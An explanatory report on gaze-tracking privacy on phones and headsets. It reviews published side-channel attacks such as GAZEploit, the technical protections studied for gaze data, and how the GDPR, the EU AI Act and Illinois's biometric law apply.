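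The researchers regard the accuracy they achieved as a lower bound, because large companies have more data and better models. That seems likely, especially as the models they used are now old. The study also found that people were more comfortable with accurate guesses than with inaccurate ones. They were somewhat or very comfortable with 66% of the accurate guesses and 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. This suggests that people may object to gaze-based profiling even if it is often wrong.

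Priva-See's results suggest that other personal data could make gaze data either redundant or more revealing. An app that can read a calendar listing appointments with an oncologist has little use for a weak medical signal from the eyes. But other data could also help explain why someone looked at an advertisement for debt advice for so long. Priva-See found an overdue electricity bill in a participant's photos and instalment payments in a calendar. With such data as well as gaze, an app's guesses could be much more reliable, though nobody seems to have tested by how much.

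### Leaks from devices that keep gaze data private

Keeping gaze data inside the operating system doesn't protect it completely, because others can observe some of what the system does with it. Two attacks on headsets show how this can expose the data.

The first, described in *GAZEploit* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), used the Vision Pro's avatar, an animated likeness of the wearer that appears in video calls and copies their eye movements. Wearers can type by looking at each key on a virtual keyboard and tapping their fingers together. Apps never receive the gaze data, but anyone watching the call can see the avatar's eyes. Wang and colleagues recorded 30 people and used software to estimate the avatar's gaze, detect when the person was typing and guess the keys.

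| Text typed | Correct on first guess | Correct within five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 38.7% | 92.1% |
| Passwords | 34.6% | 77.0% |
| Web and email addresses | 35.3% | 86.1% |
| Passcodes | 59.1% | 73.0% |

These figures are for single characters. The paper's summary reports over 80% accuracy. That holds for messages and addresses if the attacker gets five guesses per character, but not for passwords or passcodes. Messages are also easier to reconstruct, because a dictionary can rule out most combinations of letters.

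Whole passwords are much harder to recover than single characters. Wang and colleagues calculate that five candidates per character would leave only about 390,000 possibilities for an eight-character password, which a computer could try quickly. But the real password is among them only if each of its eight characters is among the five candidates for its position. If errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.77⁸, or about 12%, and for a twelve-character password it is about 4%. For six-digit passcodes, the attack found the whole code on the first attempt 8.3% of the time, compared with a one-in-a-million chance for a random guess. It found the code within 32 attempts 25% of the time, though many devices lock after fewer wrong attempts than that.

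Wang and colleagues reported the problem to Apple, which fixed it in version 1.3 of the headset's software. According to *CVE-2024-40865* (2024), an entry in the security company Tenable's list of known flaws, the headset now suspends the avatar while the virtual keyboard is active. This stops the typing attack. The avatar still shows where its wearer is looking during the rest of the call, as a person's eyes do on any video call.

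The second attack infers gaze from a headset's graphics workload, without a view of the eyes. Some headsets save computing power by drawing full detail only where the wearer is looking. Maynard, Amjad and colleagues (2026) showed in *EyeSpy* that an app can detect the resulting changes in workload and infer gaze direction from them, without permission to use the eye tracker. The average error was 4.0 to 4.4 degrees horizontally and 2.9 to 3.2 degrees vertically on two headsets, and about 1 degree on a desktop computer. They did not test a phone or try to infer anything about the users from the recovered gaze, but the headset errors are similar to those of gaze estimates from an uncalibrated phone camera.

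EyeSpy depends on the device changing its rendering in response to gaze, so it probably doesn't work on today's phones, which generally draw the whole screen at the same quality. A phone that started adjusting quality to gaze to save battery power could become vulnerable, even if it never gave apps any gaze data.

### What this means for video calls on phones

GAZEploit is more relevant to phones because a video call on a phone sends the other caller real video of the user's eyes instead of an avatar. Anyone who records the call has a collection of face and eye images. If the call is not end-to-end encrypted, the company that runs the service could analyse the video too.

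Recovering typed text from such a call would be much harder than on the headset. The letters on a phone keyboard are roughly 0.65 cm apart (about 1.2 degrees at a distance of 30 cm). Gaze estimates on a phone are usually off by one to three centimetres, even when the software has the original frames. The other caller gets compressed video and doesn't know how far away the phone is or what is on its screen. Most people also type with their thumbs and may not look at every key.

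Number pads are a more plausible target because their keys are about 2 cm apart, or 3.8 degrees of visual angle. Wang and colleagues cite GazeRevealer, an earlier attack that inferred PINs from a phone's front camera. But it required the victim to install a malicious app, which gives an attacker better access than a video call does.

People who type with Apple's Eye Tracking may be most at risk, since they have to look at each key for a moment to press it. *Hands-Free Innovation*, a post on Apple's community site, describes the feature as working with the on-screen keyboard. Wang and colleagues expected gaze typing on the iPhone to make more devices vulnerable, but they tested only the headset. Until someone tests phones, users can protect themselves by turning off the camera before they type a password or PIN during a call.

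## Which technical protections work, and at what cost?

Technical protections differ mainly in whom they keep the data from. If a phone deletes its camera frames immediately, app makers never get the pictures, but the user still has to trust the company that wrote the phone's software. Other protections change the picture or the gaze data, and one changes how companies train gaze models. Phones already use on-device processing, but researchers have tested the other methods only on computers, mostly with other teams' recordings.

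### Deleting frames and reporting only events

The simplest protection is to give apps less data. The operating system takes a camera frame, estimates where the user is looking and deletes the frame. It then compares the gaze position with the buttons on the screen. If the gaze stays on one button long enough, the system sends the app an event, such as "button selected". The app never receives a picture or a gaze position.

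Apple says its iPhone feature keeps its data on the device. *Trade-offs in Privacy-Preserving Eye Tracking through Iris Obfuscation* (Wang, Bozkir and Kasneci, 2025) reports that two headsets, Apple's Vision Pro and Microsoft's HoloLens 2, withhold raw eye images from developers, while a third, Varjo's XR-4, provides them.

Processing gaze on the phone and giving the app only events, such as button presses, protects users and bystanders from the app's maker. It doesn't reduce accuracy, because the gaze estimate itself doesn't change, and it avoids the delay of sending pictures to a server. But some apps need more than button presses. Google's test for mental fatigue, for example, depends on the length of fixations and on small drifts in gaze, so it would be impossible with events alone.

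Apps design their own buttons, which may leave a loophole. An app could put an invisible button over each post in a feed and receive an event whenever the user's gaze rested on one. This would miss quick glances but detect someone who spent five seconds looking at an advert for debt advice. The Vision Pro makes this harder by requiring a finger tap as well as a look. A phone that selects by gaze alone would need another safeguard, such as a visible mark on every button that users can select by gaze.

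If an app needs more than events, the phone could send it the rough area of the screen where the user is looking. Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026), in *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default*, tested how well this hides a person's identity, using headset images of 36 people. From the exact gaze direction in a single frame, their software identified the right person 72.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for guessing. When they rounded the direction to one of 128 cells, identification accuracy fell to 38.1%, while the average gaze error rose only from 7.14 to 7.43 degrees.

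The 38.1% may be weak evidence of lasting habits, because the software learned from earlier frames of the same recordings and half the people looked at no more than two cells. Rounding also hides who is looking better than it hides what they are looking at. At 30 cm, each cell would cover about 3 by 4 cm, or roughly a ninth of a phone screen, so an app could often still work out which post the user was looking at.

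### Disguising the face before upload

Du, Jia and colleagues (2024) designed *PrivateGaze* to protect people who must send pictures of their face to a gaze service they don't trust. They assume the service secretly keeps the pictures, learns the name and gender of the people in some of them, and trains recognition software on those pictures.

PrivateGaze replaces the user's face with a nearly standard one:

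1. In advance, the developers average between 16 and 50 photographs of different people to make a template face. They pick photographs on which the untrusted service and their own gaze estimator roughly agree.
2. On the user's device, a neural network reduces each frame to a set of numbers that describe the gaze.
3. A second network redraws the template with slight changes, mostly around the eyes, that carry this information.
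4. The device sends the redrawn face to the service, which estimates the gaze from it as usual.

During training, the networks try to keep two things small at once:

total penalty = gaze error + 75 × difference from the template

The value of 75 is a compromise between accuracy and privacy. Lower values made the gaze estimates more accurate, but software could then identify more than 20% of the pictures in a test with 15 people.

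Du and colleagues trained the system on GazeCapture's phone and tablet pictures and tested it on two other datasets, using five gaze estimators to stand in for the untrusted service. The table shows the averages.

| Test pictures | Gaze error, original | Gaze error, disguised | Person identified, original | Person identified, disguised | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people using laptops | 7.62° | 7.35° | 99.7% | 6.3% | 6.7% |
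| 56 people in a laboratory | 10.29° | 11.17° | 99.9% | 1.1% | 1.8% |

Gender recognition accuracy fell from almost 100% to 62.0% and 56.9%, which is no better than guessing, because the software had learned to give every picture the same label.

This privacy test was demanding because the recognition software trained on disguised pictures labelled with the correct names. Some rival methods failed it badly. One, B-DAP, produced pictures that people might struggle to recognise, but software identified 98.9% of them in the laptop collection. Adding random noise to every pixel didn't work well either, because enough noise to cut identification to 38.2% raised the gaze error to 32 degrees.

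PrivateGaze adds little error, but the gaze estimates were already poor without it. At a viewing distance of 30 cm, an error of 7.35 degrees is about 3.9 cm, which is barely accurate enough to tell the top of a phone screen from the bottom. Nobody has shown that PrivateGaze would preserve the half-centimetre accuracy of a well-calibrated phone, which depends on much finer detail in the eyes.

The service still learns where the user is looking, because it has to estimate gaze. Du and colleagues tested only whether the method hides identity and gender, and suggest that others could adapt it to hide age, emotion and surroundings. They acknowledge that the method offers no mathematical guarantee, so a better attack might succeed where theirs failed.

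Disguising frames could be too slow on phones. Each frame took 3.8 milliseconds on a desktop with a powerful graphics card, but 53.5 milliseconds on an older laptop, which is too slow for 30 frames a second. The software also used about 2 gigabytes of memory, a lot for a phone. To protect people from an installed app, the operating system would have to apply the disguise before the app received anything.

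### Training a model without collecting the pictures

Federated learning lets a company train a gaze model while users' pictures stay on their phones. A server sends the current model to every phone, and each phone trains it on its own pictures and sends back the model's adjusted numbers. The server averages these numbers into a new model and starts another round.

The updates can still reveal the pictures. In *PrivatEyes*, Elfares, Reisert and colleagues (2024) built an attack called DualView that generates realistic faces and adjusts them until they fit the updates a server has received. They tested it on a model trained with pictures of 15 people, then asked 60 volunteers to match the reconstructed faces to the real ones. The volunteers could re-identify all 15.

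PrivatEyes prevents this by adding secure multi-party computation, cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a result from their private data without showing the data to one another. Each phone splits its update into random-looking shares and sends one share to each of several servers. The table adapts the paper's example of three phones averaging the numbers 3, 10 and 8. The sums wrap around at 23, as hours do at 12 on a clock, so 5 + 17 + 4 = 26 becomes 3.

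| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone A | 5 | 17 | 4 | 3 |
| Phone B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Phone C | 16 | 13 | 2 | 8 |
| Server's total | 1 | 9 | 11 | 21 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes only the total. The three totals add up to 21, so the average is 7. If servers 1 and 3 secretly compared what they received from phone A, every number from 0 to 22 would still be equally likely to be the phone's value, because they would lack the share on server 2. A real system does this for every number in the model and wraps around at a number close to 2¹²⁷.

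The updates stay secret as long as at least one server is honest. If the others cheat, the calculation stops. Elfares and colleagues suggest that a trusted institution run one of the servers. Users then wouldn't need to trust the company that wants the model, provided the phone's software was honest.

The DualView attack on PrivatEyes produced no face that volunteers could match to the right person. Every phone receives the averaged models, so they can still reveal something, but they helped the attack little even when the average included only 15 people.

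The loss of accuracy comes from federated learning, not from the cryptography that PrivatEyes adds to it. On GazeCapture, the error was 4.0 degrees when all the images were held in one place and 4.7 degrees with either federated learning alone or PrivatEyes. For a phone held 30 cm away, that raises the error on the screen from 2.1 to 2.5 cm. On a smaller dataset, the cryptography increased training time from 357 to 412 seconds and communication from 1 to about 7 megabytes per round. Running all of the training under secure multi-party computation would have taken an estimated ten months.

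These times come from a data-centre graphics processor, and a phone would be much slower. PrivatEyes also needs training examples with known gaze positions, though taps could provide these. It protects people only while a company is training a model. Once the model runs in an app, it produces the same gaze data as any other gaze model.

### Adding noise to gaze data

Suppose a company publishes the total time that 100 users spent looking at an advert, and later the total for 99 of them. Anyone can subtract one figure from the other and find out how long the missing person looked. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each published figure. A procedure is differentially private if it satisfies:

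P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) in S]

*D* is the database, and *D′* is the same database with one entry added, removed or changed. *M* is the procedure that calculates a result and adds noise to it. *S* is any set of possible results, such as "more than 300 seconds", and *P* is the probability that the result is in that set. The constant *e* is about 2.718. The formula must hold for every such pair of databases and every set *S*.

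The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. With ε = 0.48, e^ε is about 1.6, so no result can be more than 1.6 times as likely with someone's data as without it. That makes it hard to tell whether the person is in the database. With ε = 48, the factor is a 21-digit number, so the guarantee is worthless.

The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell-like curve, with:

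typical size of the noise = largest change one person can cause ÷ ε

With differential privacy, if no one can add more than 10 seconds to the total and ε is 0.5, the noise will typically be about 20 seconds. That is small compared with a total of 300 seconds for 100 people, but much larger than one person's 3 seconds. Differential privacy therefore works much better for statistics about crowds than for an app that responds to one user. In its common form, it also protects people only from those who receive the published figures, because the company that adds the noise has the original data. If the phone adds the noise before sending anything, the company doesn't receive the original data.

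Gaze data create a further problem because successive positions are so similar. During a quarter-second fixation, a phone records about eight positions in nearly the same place. If it adds independent noise of about 3 cm to each one, anyone can average the eight and reduce the noise to about 1.1 cm:

noise after averaging = 3 cm ÷ √8

A naive guarantee treats each position as a separate entry, so *D* and *D′* differ by a single position. This hides that position, but the seven others in the same fixation reveal almost the same thing. To get the guarantee for the whole fixation, the developer has to add up the ε values. Eight positions at ε = 0.5 come to ε = 4, which raises the factor from 1.6 to about 55. An hour of gaze data contains thousands of fixations, so its total ε is far higher.

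*Differential Privacy for Eye-Tracking Data*, an early study from 2019, started with heatmaps, which show where people looked but not when, and warned that data with timing would expose much more. In *Differential privacy for eye tracking with temporal correlations*, Bozkir, Günlü and colleagues (2020) studied data with timing, using summaries such as the blink rate over the past 30 seconds, recalculated every half second or second. Consecutive summaries share nearly all their data, so they are even more alike than consecutive gaze positions.

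The team compared several methods of adding noise. One method splits a whole recording into slow and fast waves, adds noise to the slowest and discards the rest. Another cuts the recording into blocks and works with the changes from one value to the next, which are much less alike than the values themselves. The table shows the best classifier's accuracy at ε = 0.48. The first two columns of results come from 20 people reading in virtual reality, and the last from 17 people wearing a head-mounted tracker.

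| Noise added to | Type of document identified (guessing: 33%) | Reader identified (guessing: 5%) | Tracker wearer identified (guessing: 6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow waves of the whole recording | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Changes within blocks of 128 values | About 60% | 28% | 6% |

The first method kept the data useful but left everyone identifiable, despite its low ε. The second hid people's identities much better but made the data considerably less useful.

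The perfect scores are suspicious, though. Raising ε to 48 cut the noise by a factor of 100 but hardly changed any figure in the first row. The classifier was trained on the first half of each recording and tested on the second, and slowly varying noise runs through both halves. The classifier may have been matching that noise. If so, the 100% overstates the risk from someone who has only a different recording of the same person.

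Bozkir and colleagues also left for later work the calculation of the true ε, which would account for the remaining similarity between values. Elfares and colleagues object that this kind of method fits the noise to a particular dataset, which makes the guarantee very weak. It seems safest to treat the second row as a good experimental result and not to rely on the 0.48 figure.

Other methods lack the guarantee but aim to keep the data more useful. One is k-anonymity, which makes each person's record indistinguishable from those of at least *k* − 1 others. *Privacy-preserving Scanpath Comparison for Pervasive Eye Tracking* (2024) reports that, in earlier work, k-anonymity kept data more useful for predicting gaze than differential privacy did.

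Aziz and Komogortsev (2025), in *Privacy Enhancement for Gaze Data Using a Noise-Infused Autoencoder*, use a neural network to smooth away personal details from gaze data. The network compresses each stretch of 64 samples into 32 numbers, adds noise to those numbers and rebuilds the stretch from them. They tested this on laboratory infrared tracker recordings of 105 people, and retrained the recognition software on the protected data each time.

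| Protection | Person identified | Error in predicting gaze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 1.82° |
| Squeezing only | 34.3% | 1.17° |
| Squeezing and some noise | 14.3% | 1.33° |
| Squeezing and more noise | 10.5% | 1.41° |

Guessing would identify about 1% of people, so even at the strongest setting, the software was correct 11 times as often as chance. Aziz and Komogortsev suspect that some of the remaining identifying information is in the timing, such as people's reaction times, which their method doesn't change.

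The protected data probably scored better in the last column because the task was to predict where the eye would be 60 milliseconds later, and a smoothed signal is easier to predict. The higher score doesn't show that protection made the data more useful. Distortion is a fairer measure of how much usefulness was lost. It reached about one degree at the strongest setting, or half a centimetre on a phone, which is small compared with a phone's usual error of one to three centimetres. But much of what the network removes is fine detail that a phone barely records, so it could provide less protection on phones.

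Shifting recorded gaze positions by half a centimetre hides very little about a user's interests. The log would still show that someone spent five seconds on a debt advert and 1.5 on running shoes. To hide which post they looked at, the noise would have to be about as large as a post and stay constant throughout each look, because noise that varied during a look would average out. An app that scrolls or selects by gaze couldn't work with such data.

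### Hiding the iris

Iris obfuscation changes the iris pattern in an eye image but tries to preserve the eye's shape and position. It is meant for developers or researchers who need the images themselves. In 2025, Wang and colleagues benchmarked five methods on images from cameras inside virtual-reality headsets. For each image, software found the iris, altered it, restored the bright reflections that some gaze estimators rely on, and pasted the iris back.

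Blurring, adding noise and lowering the resolution all degrade the image. *Privacy-Preserving Eye Videos using Rubber Sheet Model* (Chaudhary and Pelz, 2020) introduced the rubber-sheet method, which stretches a different iris pattern to fit the eye. Style transfer repeatedly adjusts the iris until its texture statistically resembles that of another eye.

The table shows each method at its strongest setting. Identification was tested among 152 people, and the gaze error is for a neural network that estimates gaze directly from the image, as most phone systems do. Impersonation is the share of attempts in which software accepted an altered eye image as belonging to the person whose iris was used to alter it.

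| Method | Person identified | Gaze error | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 3.19° | 0.1% |
| Blurring | 94.9% | 3.20° | 0.1% |
| Noise | 94.8% | 3.26° | 0.1% |
| One-fifth resolution | 27.8% | 5.29° | 0.9% |
| Rubber sheet | 6.9% | 19.57° | 24.5% |
| Style transfer | 69.6% | 3.33° | 1.2% |

Blurring and noise were practically useless, although earlier studies with older recognition software had found them effective. The rubber sheet method hid people's identities best, but it ruined the gaze estimates and made it easier to impersonate someone else. It barely affected gaze estimators that first locate the outline of the iris and pupil, whose error was 7.01 degrees with the method and 6.97 without it, but these estimators were much less accurate to begin with.

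Wang and colleagues prefer style transfer for keeping the pictures useful, though they say no method is best at everything. They emphasise that it cut identification by a second recognition program to 6.4%, but that program identifies people by the same texture statistics that style transfer changes. The ordinary recognition program in the table still recognised more than two-thirds of the images. Style transfer also takes far more computing than the simpler methods.

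A determined attacker could probably identify people more often than any of these figures indicate, because the recognition software was trained only on unaltered eyes. Du's team let its attacker train on disguised pictures, which is closer to what a company with a large collection of pictures could do.

Iris obfuscation solves a fairly minor problem for phones, since most current front cameras can't capture an iris sharply enough to recognise it. It also leaves the rest of the face unchanged.

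### When a picture looks like nothing

A lensless camera replaces the lens with a thin patterned mask that spreads light from each point across the whole sensor. The raw image is a blur in which nobody could recognise an eye, but software can still estimate gaze from it. These cameras are attractive for headsets because they are thin, and their developers often say they are good for privacy.

In September 2026, Vimalkanth and Mitra published an audit of that claim. They took ordinary eye images of 36 people from a headset dataset and simulated what a lensless camera would have recorded. Their software identified the right person in 96.7% of the lensless images, compared with 97.7% of the originals.

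The software may have recognised people by something other than their eyes. Six numbers describing the brightness of each picture and the position of the eye in it were enough to identify people with 95.5% accuracy. People wear a headset at slightly different heights and angles, and all the images of one person seem to come from the same session. Accuracy also fell to 91.5% when the test frames were further in time from the training frames. Vimalkanth and Mitra tried to remove the six cues mathematically and still got 95.1%, but only recordings from separate days could show whether the software would recognise someone after they took the headset off and put it back on.

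The results are also limited because the team simulated the camera, assumed the attacker already had labelled images of all 36 people, and used one known mask for everyone. A secret mask that differed between devices might protect people better. The percentages don't apply to phones, because the images came from cameras a few centimetres from the eye and phones use ordinary lenses.

One part of the audit is still relevant to phones, because an app's maker might promise to upload only the numbers a neural network computes from a picture, never the picture itself. In the audit, the 192 numbers that one network computed from each image were enough to identify 94.3% of people, and a simple eight-number summary of them was enough to identify 93.2%. Such a promise therefore gives little assurance of privacy unless someone has tested what the numbers reveal.

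### Comparing the methods

| Protection | Keeps data from | What remains exposed | Cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-device processing, events only | App makers | Selections; everything to the operating system | None in accuracy; rules out apps that need continuous gaze | Already in use |
| PrivateGaze | Gaze service | Where the user looks | From 0.3° better to 0.9° worse; 4–54 ms a frame; 2 GB of memory | Laptop and laboratory pictures |
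| PrivatEyes | Companies training a model | The averaged model | 0.7° on phone and tablet pictures; 15% more training time | Phone, laptop and headset pictures |
| Noise on changes in gaze summaries | Recipients of released data | General patterns; 6–28% of people identified | Document recognition falls to about 60% | Head-mounted trackers |
| Autoencoder with noise | Recipients of gaze data | Interests and timing; 10.5% identified | About 1° of distortion | Laboratory tracker |
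| Iris obfuscation | Recipients of eye images | The rest of the eye region | 0–16° of gaze error | Headset cameras |
| Lensless camera | People looking at the raw image | Identity, to software | Not measured against a normal camera | Simulated headset camera |

For most people, on-device processing with events is the best of these protections. It keeps faces, rooms and bystanders out of the app's reach, and it doesn't depend on guessing which attack someone will try. The other methods are for cases where data have to leave the phone, and developers can combine them. For example, a company could train its model with PrivatEyes, run it inside the operating system and add noise to any statistics it publishes.

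None of the methods in the table protects data that a user knowingly gives to an app, because they all work by withholding something the recipient doesn't need. For example, a parent might let a reading-tutor app follow a child's gaze so that it can help with difficult lines. The phone can delete the frames and withhold the child's face, but the app needs data showing where the child got stuck. Noise that hid this from the app's maker would also stop the app from working.

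Cryptography has the same limit. Secure multi-party computation hides the inputs to a calculation but reveals the agreed result, which for the tutor is the sensitive part. Once the maker has a record of the child's reading difficulties, nothing on the phone can prevent the maker from copying it, keeping it for years or selling it.

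## Which laws cover gaze data from a phone?

Most privacy laws protect particular types of data, and few mention gaze. *The Intricacies of Gaze Tracking* (2024), an overview by the law firm Perkins Coie, found that existing privacy and biometric laws did not explicitly refer to gaze tracking. Whether a law applies usually depends on what a company does with gaze data, and in Illinois on whether the company ever receives them.

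### The GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is any information relating to an identifiable person. A gaze log attached to a user account is personal data even if it contains only times and screen positions. A company needs a legal ground, such as consent, to use the log. It must also state why it is collecting the data, collect no more than that purpose requires, and delete the data when it no longer needs them.

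The GDPR can still apply to gaze data after names are removed. The EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025 that coded records can be personal data for an organisation that can link them back to people, but not for a recipient with no realistic way of doing so. An app maker that keeps the link between codes and accounts is therefore still bound by the GDPR. A research partner that receives only the coded gaze log might not be, since it is hard to identify one person among thousands from eye movements alone.

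Article 9 of the GDPR gives stronger protection to special categories of data, including data on health, sexual orientation, religion and political opinions. Companies can't process these without explicit consent or another narrow exception. Biometric data are on the list only when a company uses them to identify someone. Without that condition, almost any photograph of a face would have the same protection as a medical record, because it could be used to identify the person in it. Biometric identification gets extra protection because people can't replace a face or an iris as they would a stolen password.

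Software needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR if it turns an eye image into an iris code to recognise the person, but not if it uses the image only to estimate a screen position, at least on biometric grounds.

Gaze data can still become special category data because of what they reveal. Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required the head of a publicly funded body to declare private interests. An ethics commission published part of the declaration online, which could include the name of a spouse or partner. The Court of Justice ruled that publishing the name amounted to processing special category data because, although a name isn't sensitive in itself, readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name.

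Two later rulings broadened this protection. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court said the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024, in *Lindenapotheke*, the Court held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even though the customer may be buying them for someone else.

An app that uses gaze to label people as probably autistic is therefore very likely processing health data, however inaccurate the labels are. It is less clear whether a gaze log counts as health data before anyone analyses it. Anyone can draw a conclusion from a partner's name, but inferring a diagnosis from fixations takes a trained model and involves a lot of error. No court seems to have ruled on inferences this weak. A log showing that someone kept returning to posts about HIV treatment would be harder to defend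 as ordinary data, because interpreting it requires no model. A log showing that someone looked at an advert for debt advice for five seconds would probably not qualify for special protection, because money troubles are not a special category.

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. As of 1 July 2026, they still had to go through the EU's legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

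### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems and their use, defines an emotion recognition system as one intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The Act's definition of biometric data is wider than the GDPR's because the data don't have to be capable of identifying anyone. Eye movements could therefore count as biometric data even if they can't identify the person. *Teaching without emotions*, a legal blog post, includes data derived from gaze in this definition.

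Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the main reason for the ban is the imbalance of power, which leaves workers and students particularly vulnerable. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the ban. The table gives examples from two summaries of the guidelines, CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* and one by EPALE, an EU platform for adult education.

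| Use | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A call centre uses webcams to track its employees' anger | Yes |
| A school assesses students' motivation by recognising their emotions | Yes |
| Exam software tracks students' eyes to catch them using forbidden material | No, if it infers no emotions |
| An employer detects fatigue in pilots to prevent accidents | No, because fatigue is a physical state |
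| An online language course detects learners' emotions | No, because it is outside the workplace and education institutions |

The distinction between fatigue and emotion matters for phones because tiredness is one of the few states that researchers have detected with a phone's camera. An employer could probably test for tiredness on work phones without breaking this ban. The GDPR would still apply, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system the AI Act doesn't ban may still be unlawful under other laws.

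Other distinctions are harder to apply. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reports that detecting a smile is not emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy is. By the same logic, a school could record that a pupil looked away from the screen, but not conclude that the pupil was bored. The ban's wording mentions only emotions, while the Act's definition of emotion recognition also includes intentions. *Teaching without emotions* interprets the ban as covering both, in which case it could apply to exam software that labels a student as intending to cheat.

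Another ban applies in every setting, including consumer apps. It prohibits AI that uses biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. If gaze counts as biometric data, an app that used it to infer users' sexual orientation would be illegal even with their explicit consent, which might be enough under the GDPR alone.

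Where emotion recognition is legal, whoever uses it must tell the people exposed to it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that a regulation amending the Act was published on 24 July 2026. The regulation postponed the stricter duties for high-risk systems, including emotion recognition, to 2 December 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The duty to tell people still applies from 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the deferral of the rule on marking AI-generated content does not extend to this duty. Whoever runs a game that reads players' emotions from their eyes must therefore already tell the players, but does not have to meet the high-risk duties until December 2027.

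### Illinois's biometric law

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law and no federal law specifically on biometric data (Myers, 2025, *The Death of Plain Meaning*). The most important state law is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), because it lets individuals sue. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and up to $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated collection from the same person by the same method counts as one violation. Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* reports an April 2026 ruling that extends this limit to cases already pending.

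The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a biometric identifier. *740 ILCS 14/10* defines a biometric identifier as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. The list doesn't include gaze, so someone who sues over gaze tracking has to argue that the software also scanned the iris or face geometry. That argument is plausible because gaze software usually marks the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth.

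The definition also excludes photographs, but Illinois courts have increasingly allowed claims over face scans made from them. Myers, then a law student, argues that the courts are misreading the statute and that the legislature should amend it to cover pictures that could yield biometric data. Under the courts' approach, saving a picture of someone's eyes does not in itself violate the statute, but running software on it may.

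A scan must also be able to identify someone, according to the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024). Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends had uploaded photographs of him. Facebook turned each face into a string of numbers, compared it with stored templates of the uploader's friends, and then deleted the numbers. The trial judge thought it unreasonable to require consent from strangers. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because BIPA protects any "person", customer or not. But it ruled for Meta, since the evidence indicated that the numbers could not identify anyone. Face recognition works by comparing such numbers with a stored template, and Facebook had no template of Zellmer.

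According to Troutman Pepper Locke, an Illinois federal judge held in *Lewis v. Maverick Transportation* that people who sue do not have to allege that a company used their data to identify them. The two rulings are compatible, because a scan could identify someone even if nobody uses it that way. *Clarifying Biometric Privacy Rights* (Ferrero, 2025) proposes that a scan should count if any organisation could use it to identify the person. Sharp eye images could produce such a scan, but face measurements that exist for a fraction of a second and yield only a screen position probably would not.

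The most important ruling for phones is the Seventh Circuit's *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*, from August 2026. Samsung's photo app made templates of the faces in users' pictures, and the plaintiffs said they couldn't turn this off. The court upheld the dismissal of the case because BIPA applies only to companies with some control over the data. The plaintiffs hadn't alleged that the templates left the phone or that Samsung could access them. The court compared Samsung to the maker of a camera lucida, a prism that helps people draw portraits, because the maker has no control over the portraits its customers keep.

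This rewards companies for processing images on the phone, which is also the design that best protects privacy. But it makes false claims about on-device processing harder to challenge. The Seventh Circuit acknowledged that companies know far more about their systems than consumers do, but it still required the plaintiffs to give a plausible account of how Samsung controlled the data before they could demand its internal documents. The court did not accept Samsung's privacy policy, which said the company "may collect" biometrics, as enough.

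The ruling does not protect companies that receive the data, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026). A month earlier, the same court revived a suit against Gunnar Optiks, whose virtual try-on tool for glasses allegedly scanned customers' faces and transmitted the data, as DiCello Levitt's *Seventh Circuit Revives Illinois Biometric Privacy Class Action Against Gunnar Optiks* (2026) reports. That decision addressed only a health care exemption, so it didn't settle whether the company had broken the law.

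### Lawsuits about eyes

No court seems to have decided whether gaze data alone fall under BIPA. The closest cases are students' lawsuits over online exams. In *Thakkar et al v. ProctorU Inc*, students claimed that eye movements and facial expressions were face geometry. The judge dismissed the case because the company's terms of service required Alabama law, according to Inside Class Actions' *Alabama Federal Court Finds Choice of Law Provision Bars BIPA Privacy Lawsuit* (2022). A suit over eye and gaze monitoring at DePaul University failed because the university offers loans and was therefore exempt from BIPA as a financial institution, according to *Lawsuit Claims DePaul's Respondus Remote Exam Proctoring Tool Infringed on Ill. Students' Privacy Rights*.

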